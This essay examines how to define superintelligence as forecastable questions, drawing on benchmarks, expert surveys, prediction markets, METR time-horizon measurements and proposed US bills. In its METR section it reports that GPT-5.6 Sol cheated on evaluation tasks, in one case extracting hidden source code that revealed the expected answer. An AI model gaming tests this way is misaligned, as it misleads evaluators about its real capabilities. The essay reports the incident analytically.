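The Yang–Mills result of 26 October shows how a committee can check the first condition without reading the proof. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense. Five outside physicists confirmed that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished and that the committee did not claim to understand it fully. The result covers only half of the official prize problem, and Edward Witten, who helped write the problem statement, guesses that the other half is "pretty far off".

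The October manuscripts are more mixed, because only some of them have Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Seventeen out of 722 is a low rate of known error, but reviewers had had little time to look for errors.

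Human understanding is further behind. One manuscript, which has a Lean certificate, claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which optimisation tasks are hard even to approximate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs was yet understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the manuscript read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

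A forecaster can count a problem as solved once the first two conditions hold. The third matters if the forecaster cares about what people can learn from the system, which is a different ability and needs its own test.

None of this covers reasoning whose conclusions nobody can check quickly. Mathematics has exact rules and its answers are right or wrong, so developers can train a model on its own successes and failures. A legal strategy or a central bank's judgement about inflation gives a much weaker training signal. Superhuman mathematics by 2026 is therefore only modest evidence about superhuman judgement, and a threshold for reasoning should cover both. A workable version could require the system to outperform expert teams on new problems in mathematics, law, engineering and policy, as judged by people who don't know whose work they are reading.

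### Science

A scientist has to choose a question worth asking, design an experiment that could answer it, get the experiment to work and recognise when a surprising result comes from a contaminated sample. Superhuman science would mean doing all this better than the best research groups. Biology and chemistry exams test almost none of it, and the closest evidence comes from particular discoveries and a few trials in real laboratories.

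AI systems already contribute to some of these steps. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which many AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compete in tournaments to find the best hypothesis. People still run the experiments that test whether the winning hypothesis is true.

It can be hard to tell how much an AI model contributed to a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The two accounts could both be true. Claude might have added an important step to the group's work, or it might have passed the group's findings on to other researchers.

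A record of everything the model had access to, with the date on which it first stated the hypothesis, would help settle whether AI can choose which question to study. Checking the enzyme in a laboratory can't settle this, because the enzyme's existence isn't in dispute. Without such records, a forecaster should count a discovery of this kind as evidence that AI is useful to scientists and leave open whether it can choose the question.

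The best-controlled evidence concerns people with little laboratory training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of virology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (about 5%), compared with five without it (about 7%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a typical novice's chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped a good deal or slightly hindered.

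The trial ran in the summer of 2025, so the models it tested were more than a year old by late 2026, and it tells us little about current ones. It also measured how well models teach beginners rather than how well they do science. It does give a reason to distrust written tests, since models that do well on questions about laboratory methods did not reliably help novices complete the work.

A better test would give the system and several expert groups the same laboratory budget for two years, let each choose its own questions, and ask an independent laboratory to repeat the main findings. Panels would then rank the confirmed results without knowing their origin. This test would be slow and expensive, but a forecaster who uses a quicker substitute, such as counting papers, should expect developers to optimize for the substitute.

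### Simulation

"Superhuman at simulation" can mean skill at modeling the world, so that after a limited look at an unfamiliar system, the AI predicts its behavior better than experts do. It can also mean using simulation in place of experiments, so that a drug or an aircraft part needs less real-world testing. An AI could be superb at modeling and still be unable to replace many experiments.

Progress on model building has been quick. In unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules as compact symbolic models and needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Other systems learn a model of the world from video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a text description and lets a user explore it in real time, though the environment stayed consistent for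 only a few minutes. Neither result shows that a system could model a liver, because the games have a small set of exact rules and the generated environments only have to look right.

Weather forecasting is the strongest example of simulation replacing a slower method. Price and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, trained a model called GenCast on decades of past weather. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. But weather suits this approach unusually well, because forecasters have an enormous archive to learn from and find out within days whether they were right. No such archive exists for the effects of a molecule that chemists have never made.

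Where simulation isn't precise enough, the real-time limit on experiments still applies. Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples. More intelligence doesn't remove the limit, for at least three reasons.

The first is that small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and doubles every $d$ days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit $\varepsilon_{\max}$, which happens after

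$$t = d \, \log_2 \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\varepsilon_0}$$

days. If $d$ is 2 and the limit is a thousand times the starting error (both invented figures), the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only another 20. A brilliant forecaster with the same instruments would still lose track of the system eventually.

The second difficulty is that a simulation can only use facts that somebody has measured. If nobody knows how strongly a new compound binds to a certain protein, a simulator must calculate it from more basic physics or wait for a laboratory to measure it. The third difficulty is that the computation needed to treat many interacting particles exactly can grow exponentially with their number. Approximations often work well, but the usual way to find out whether one works in a new case is to do the experiment.

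Waiting for experiments can take up most of a project's time even when thinking is almost instant. In a hypothetical ten-year research programme, people spend six years thinking and four years waiting for experiments. A system that thinks ten times faster finishes in 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. One that thinks a million times faster still needs four years. If good simulation makes half of the experiments unnecessary and the rest take as long as before, the first system finishes in 2.6 years.

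Skill at model building belongs in the threshold for a working definition of superintelligence. A fair test is whether the system can predict the results of experiments that laboratories have planned but not yet run. How far simulation can replace experiment depends on the subject being studied as much as on the AI system, so it is better treated as an assumption about the world than as part of the threshold.

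### Robotics

Superhuman robotics would mean handling objects in unfamiliar places better than a skilled electrician, nurse or cook, by the margin specified in the definition. Industrial robots have long been stronger and more precise than people at fixed tasks, but they lack generality.

Household work is a good test of generality because every home is different. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long household tasks in a detailed simulator, and the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. But the same year, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they hadn't seen in training, although they didn't always succeed.

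Robots in paid work can do a narrow task for a long time. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid had spent some months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading over 90,000 metal parts in more than 1,250 hours of operation. The company's own figures are evidence of endurance at a single workstation, where the parts arrive in a known position, but they are little evidence of whether the same machine could change a tyre.

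All of this evidence dates from 2025, and AI can change a lot in a year, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum for late 2026 than as a full account of AI's abilities then. The tests also have gaps. Simulators get friction and soft materials slightly wrong, and a task-completion score doesn't show whether the robot took ten times as long as a person or would have been safe near a child.

In Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability over virtually all domains of human activity, which would seem to include physical work such as plumbing. Yet a footnote places predictions about general robotics outside the scope of their work, along with legal and regulatory constraints. The omission is reasonable in a report about the growth of machine intelligence. But a forecaster who uses both the report's definition and its account of how AI might reach ASI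 can't assume that the two cover the same activities.

A forecaster can explicitly restrict the definition to cognitive tasks, or include physical work and specify which robots the system may use, such as any on sale that year. Without that rule, an excellent controller could fail the test because nobody had built a good enough robotic hand.

### Limits on any system

A threshold should not demand something impossible. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind even a superintelligence.

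| Limit | What it means | Consequence for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light; erasing information costs energy; a finite space with finite energy holds finite information | Speed can't grow without end |
| Real time | Some processes can't be simulated precisely enough | Apply speed requirements to thinking, and let experiments take their time |
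| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and energy | Don't treat a design as a finished product |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and some facts are out of reach | Compare predictions with the best achievable ones, since perfect ones may not exist |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computation as they grow than anyone could supply | Accept good approximate answers |
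| Logic | Some true statements have no proof within a given system of axioms, and no program can tell in every case whether another will halt | Don't require an answer to every well-formed question |

Present-day chips are far from some of these limits. They use much more than the minimum energy for erasing one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Communication delay already matters, because a message takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back. That is a long time for a program, so copies of a system on different continents can't behave like a single fast mind.

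The limits from complexity are less settled than those from physics because several rest on conjectures. One conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds roughly that no algorithm can solve a certain standard logic problem much faster than exhaustive search. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, among other results. If the disproof is correct, some calculations that researchers assumed were infeasible may be difficult but possible. Genewein and colleagues add that complexity limits usually describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with much less computation.

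The list doesn't help with the questions people ask most often. Its authors acknowledge that nobody can derive from it whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1800. A scenario that includes one of these achievements needs a separate argument that the achievement is possible, and another for how long the physical work would take.

### Combining the domains

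With a threshold for each domain, the forecaster still has to say how many of them a system must meet. Take a forecaster who gives these chances that AI will pass each threshold by 2030 (all four are invented):

- reasoning, 0.9
- science, 0.5
- simulation, 0.6
- robotics, 0.2

If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.054.$$

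Without robotics it is 0.27. The rule for combining the domains therefore changes the answer a great deal before anyone has disagreed about AI:

| Rule | Chance by 2030, if independent |
|---|---|
| At least one domain | 0.98 |
| At least three of the four | 0.37 |
| Reasoning, science and simulation | 0.27 |
| All four | 0.054 |

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because more computing power would help in every domain, and a system that was superhuman at science could help design better robots. If success in one domain tends to come with success in the others, the chance of passing all four tests is higher than the product of the separate chances. It still can't exceed the chance of passing the least likely test, robotics, so it is at most 0.2. Without robotics, the limit is 0.5.

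To get a figure between those extremes, the forecaster can assume that a fast world and a slow world are equally likely, and treat the domains as independent within each. The chances below are again invented, and each domain's chances in the two worlds average to its original chance.

| Domain | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Simulation | 0.90 | 0.30 |
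| Robotics | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the fast world, the chance of passing all four is 1 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.31, and in the slow world it is zero. The average is 0.15, nearly three times the figure under independence. Without robotics, the same method gives 0.40.

The least advanced domain has the most influence on these results. Raising the chance for reasoning from 0.9 to 1 increases the independent figure from 0.054 to 0.06 and leaves the upper limit at 0.2. Adding the same 0.1 to robotics increases the figure to 0.081 and the limit to 0.3. Under the strictest rule, the last domain to pass its threshold also sets the date. If AI passed the reasoning threshold in 2027, simulation in 2030, science in 2031 and robotics in 2038, superintelligence would arrive in 2038, and another breakthrough in mathematics would not make that date earlier.

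When several domains are likely to reach their thresholds at about the same time, a forecaster who uses the median date for the slowest one will predict too early a date for the whole set. Suppose three domains each have an even chance of passing by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that all three have passed by then is one in eight, so the median date for the set is later than 2032.

Averaging the scores is usually a mistake. A system with 100 points in three domains and none in robotics averages 75, the same as a system with 75 in each, but the two would have very different effects on the world. If it seems reasonable to let strength in one domain offset weakness in another, the definition can still set a minimum by requiring the system to at least match the median professional in every domain and beat the best teams in, say, three of the four.

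A forecaster can also count the same ability twice. Model building is part of good science, and robots learn much of what they can do in simulators, so a separate simulation test partly repeats the others. Dropping it raises the independent figure for the remaining three domains from 0.054 to 0.09, only because there is one fewer condition to multiply. A long list of overlapping domains can therefore make superintelligence look misleadingly remote.

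Most forecasts would be clearest with two dates, one for cognitive work alone and one that includes physical work. Most public evidence concerns cognitive work, but a scenario in which AI runs factories and hospitals without people also depends on physical work.

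## Writing the definition as a question that can be settled

Two forecasters who agree on a threshold for every domain can still end up arguing in 2035 about whether AI has crossed it. Resolution criteria settle such arguments in advance. Take the claim "AI will do better biology than the best research groups by 2032". To turn it into a question, a forecaster has to write down:

- **The event.** Somebody must be able to observe it. For example, independent judges rank the AI's findings above those of 20 named laboratories.
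- **The evidence.** The rules might accept only tests by an outside organisation, or a company's own announcement as well.
- **The decider.** This could be a named person, a panel, a poll of users or an official statistic.
- **The deadline.** A system might exist in December 2032 and its test results might come out the following March, so the rules need one date for the system and a later one for the evidence.
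- **The condition, if there is one.** "By 2032, if no government halts development" is a different forecast from "by 2032".

The rules should also cover the case where nobody runs the test. If the answer defaults to "no", forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will pay to run it.

### Expert surveys

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for dates several times. Its 2023 survey found a 69-year gap between machines outperforming humans at every task (2047) and the automation of every occupation (2116). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2022 survey asked nearly identical questions and also found this gap, which was even wider then (2060 and 2164). The dates differ at lower probabilities too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 10% dates are 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

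The date for automating all occupations should not be later than the date for machines outdoing people at every task, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later date to economic deployment, which takes longer than capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become "fully automatable", which is also about what machines could do, not when they would replace workers. The gap more likely arises because "every task" is abstract, while "all occupations" makes people think of surgeons and priests. A forecaster can check for this by answering both versions and trying to reconcile the dates before publishing either.

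Surveys can also use one name for different events. AI Impacts and an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), both asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. In the earlier survey, HLMI only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date was around 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of HLMI, and 2075 for a 90% chance. The AI Impacts date of 2047 is similar but refers to a much harder event, which suggests that experts had come to expect faster progress. A reader who compared only the dates might conclude that experts had barely changed their minds in a decade.

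Compilations make the problem worse. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists 50% dates of 2060, 2061 and 2068 from three surveys, all under the label HLMI. The 2060 date comes from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who had reworded the definition. Because of that rewording, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 survey's data with its own.

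### Questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines the public's forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. In late July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general" AI system. Both require a single system to pass four tests:

| | "Weakly general" | "First general" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person | Pass a two-hour version with images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
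| Exams | Beat three-quarters of test-takers at SAT mathematics | Do well in every subject of a broad knowledge test |
| Language or code | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Solve interview-level programming problems |
| Other | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

A system could pass either set of tests and still be far from superintelligent. Language models could do the SAT mathematics years ago, so the 2028 date now depends mostly on the video game, the Turing test and whether anyone gives one system all four tests. The model car probably accounts for much of the four-year gap, since it is the only task that requires handling physical objects.

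Precise criteria can therefore end up testing something other than what people wanted to know. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user of the play-money prediction market Manifold asked whether the system that satisfies the "first general" question will be general enough for him to call it AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it won't be, although only a handful of people had bet.

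The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a panel's judgement instead. In its June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put AGI at 2050. The bar was high: AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date was also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat these two medians as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

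$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, at the date when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The panel's 2050 is later than Metaculus's 2028 partly because the panel's forecast is for a harder event and is conditional, while Metaculus's is unconditional. Some of the 22-year gap is real disagreement about AI, but nobody can tell how much from the two dates.

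A few questions concern superintelligence itself. One on Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, so it need only match them, not greatly exceed them. The median was 42 months in late 2024, according to casens in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. Forecasters were extremely unsure, putting a quarter of the probability below 12 months and a quarter above 142, with 2% on less than a day and 11% on more than 50 years. By October 2025 the median had fallen to 33 months, and a related question about a "superintelligent oracle" had a median of 22 months.

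Adding 33 months to August 2028 does not give a median date of 2031 for superintelligence, because medians don't add up that way when the distributions have long tails. As an invented example, suppose weak AGI is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and superintelligence is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 9. Each median is 2 years, so the medians sum to 4. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18, and their median is 10.

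Other question writers set no criteria. Manifold has a market on whether six months or less will separate AGI from superintelligence, which depends on monthly user polls that leave both terms undefined. This avoids silly results, such as a question that depends on a video game, and lets users consider evidence nobody foresaw. But opinion can shift without any change in AI. When the market opened in 2024, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the market's author projected a consensus by February 2025. The US government now calls all AI "super intelligence", which makes it even riskier to poll people without defining the word.

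### One model, two scores

A benchmark score can leave a question unsettled, even though it seems to require no judgement. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, an AI plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

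The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of dropping them.

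| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The question "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" would therefore have two defensible answers, depending on which harness was used.

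OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game again (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint seems fair, since customers can use both settings. But the standard harness treats all companies alike, and scores from different harnesses aren't comparable. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

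The human baseline is just as ambiguous. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%, because most people waste moves. "Human level" on this test could therefore mean 100% or about 48%.

A question about AI's effects on the world should probably accept any harness that the public can use, as long as it has no built-in help for the particular games. A question about which company leads should use the standard harness. Both questions should name a published table and the date of the copy that counts, because published scores can change. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of the scores had changed, and that Astra's hallucination rate had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back.

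Even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. ARC Prize said so when it launched the test, and repeated after Astra's result that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it, is how long people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of this kind:

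$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 1.5 (invented figures) would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, a stricter measure that METR also reports, would be 1.6 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs. The model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

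The measure is popular with forecasters because hours are easy to understand and the trend has been steep. But METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in summer 2026. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the horizon three ways:

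- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours.

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. A question such as "Will a model reach a horizon of 40 hours by July 2026?" would resolve "no" under the usual practice and "yes" under the other two. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend if the forecaster cares about useful work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating isn't a neutral choice, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

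Specifying the usual practice doesn't solve everything, because the intervals are so wide. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, which contains her whole 20th-to-80th percentile range. Since ten months remained, she reasonably concluded that she had been too cautious, but a measurement that imprecise couldn't show whether her 24 hours was better than somebody else's 40. A question can avoid some of this problem by requiring the lower end of the interval to pass the threshold, though it would then resolve "yes" later.

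Extrapolating the horizon by counting doublings is also difficult, because doublings can differ in how hard they are to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

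METR revised its tests in November. In the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The revision probably makes the tests more informative, but "METR's time horizon" now refers to two sets of tasks, so a forecast that uses the term should name the version.

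Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts the horizon at an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference depends on who is timed, since an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's figures. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's tasks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that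 none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

### Definitions that trigger a rule

A law that is meant to prevent or control superintelligence needs a trigger that officials can observe while the system is still under construction.

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), handles this by using two definitions. Its "artificial superintelligence" must have, or be easy to modify to have, all of these characteristics:

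- It can work autonomously for "long stretches of time" towards broad goals in open-ended environments.
- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control".

This is a low bar for superintelligence, because "match" and "most" describe something closer to AGI. The bill also doesn't specify which humans the system must match or how long a stretch is. But no company's duties depend on the definition. Developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and provide their code and model weights on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition only guides the programme, which would tell Congress how close tested systems were to superintelligence and suggest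 responses, including nationalisation.

Training on that scale is hard to hide. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (an invented but plausible figure). A cluster of 30,000 chips then needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{30{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 96 days. An official could learn about the chips and the electricity supply before training began, and could intervene before it ended. Nobody could establish in advance that the finished system would match humans at most tasks.

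More depends on the definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

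"A broad range" ordinarily means less than "most", and a prosecutor might argue that systems already on sale can match people across a broad range of tasks. Press reports, such as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, describe a stricter test in which the AI has to surpass human abilities across most fields. Whether the bill prohibits existing products could depend on whether it covers AI that matches people or only AI that surpasses them. The disempowerment test avoids comparing AI with people, but only a catastrophe would show conclusively that an AI could disempower them, so officials would have to infer that ability from safer tests.

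The bill also has an earlier trigger. The House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place, according to The Standard. Neither chamber has passed the bill, but Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim.

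The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is more demanding than the definition in either American bill. It sets no trigger, which is fine for a public appeal, but a draft treaty needs one so that inspectors have something to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

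Lower limits cover more of the projects that might lead to superintelligence, but they are harder to enforce. At the same speed per chip, a thousand chips could do 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and that many fit in an ordinary data centre. Any fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year (an invented rate), a system that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the triggers in both American bills. The House bill would let the new department's secretary adjust its figure annually. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which might take too long to keep up with improvements in algorithms.

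### "Superintelligence by 2035" as three questions

Someone who forecasts "superintelligence by 2035" could mean any of the following. The thresholds and probabilities are invented.

1. **A test (45%).** Will an AI system that exists by 31 December 2035 beat teams of specialists in at least 38 of 40 families of new cognitive tasks, by at least 0.10 on a quality scale from 0 to 1? Five judges, named before forecasting opens, will set the tasks and mark the answers without knowing whose they are. They have until the end of 2036. If they don't run the test, the question is void.
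2. **An audit (15%).** By 31 December 2035, will any company have run its AI research for six months with nobody on its staff choosing, checking or correcting the work, and made at least as much progress as in the six months before? An outside auditor must confirm it from the company's records by the end of 2036. If there is no audit, the answer is no.
3. **A survey (25%).** In January 2036, will more than half of a panel of 200 researchers, chosen in 2027, agree that AI greatly exceeded the best humans at virtually all tasks, including physical ones, by the end of 2035?

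The test and the audit could easily give different results. A system might pass the test by beating the specialists in 39 families but fail the audit because every company still kept people in charge of research, out of caution or because the law required it. Another might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at law and policy, and so pass the audit but fail the test. The panel might answer "no" about a system that passed both, because robots still couldn't rewire a house, or "yes" about one that had cured several diseases but won only 37 families.

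The rules for missing evidence affect the probabilities too. The 45% is conditional on the judges running the test, because the question is void if they don't. The 15% counts every future in which a company automates its research but never lets an auditor in as a "no". If the forecaster thinks such secrecy is likely, their probability that research will have run without people by 2035 could be well above 15%.

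## Assumptions about compute and automated research

Whether any of those three questions resolves "yes" by 2035 depends on how fast AI improves until then. A forecaster has to make assumptions about how much effective compute developers will have and how much AI will speed up AI research.

### Growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

- Hardware (1.5): a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a trend that has lasted six decades.
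- Investment (2.5): spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade.
- Algorithms (3): each year, reaching a given level of performance takes about a third of the computation it took the year before.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. Over five years the unrounded figure gives

$$11.25^5 \approx 180{,}000.$$

If investment stops growing, the yearly factor is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and five years give only about 1,850.

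A hundredfold difference in compute can shift a forecast date by only a few years. Many forecasters assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of ability. The AI Futures Project does so when it converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that assumption, the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, progress is 62% as fast, and a system that would have arrived in five years takes about eight.

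The figure of 1,850 also slightly understates the contribution of hardware. A developer with a flat budget still buys new chips every year, and most of its old ones keep working. Counting all the working chips roughly doubles the five-year total. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the factor of 3 depends partly on investment and would probably fall if investment stalled.

The algorithm factor is the hardest to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of 6 for modern models, which would raise the five-year total from 180,000 to nearly 6 million. If AI already helped produce some of the recent gains in algorithms, a forecaster who extrapolates those gains and then adds a speed-up from AI counts part of that speed-up twice.

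### What the compute buys

Developers can spend extra compute on larger training runs, on letting a model reason for longer, or on running more copies, but compute spent on one of these is unavailable for the others. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and its effective compute grows a thousandfold (these figures are invented). It could run 10 million copies of the same model. If it trains a better model that needs 100 times as much computation per step, it can run 100,000 copies. If each copy also reasons for ten times as many steps, it can run 10,000 copies, the same number as before.

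The choice between extra copies and a better model affects which definition of superintelligence the company's AI is likely to meet first. Extra copies help most when the definition compares the AI with a whole research field, while a better model helps most when it requires the doubled gap.

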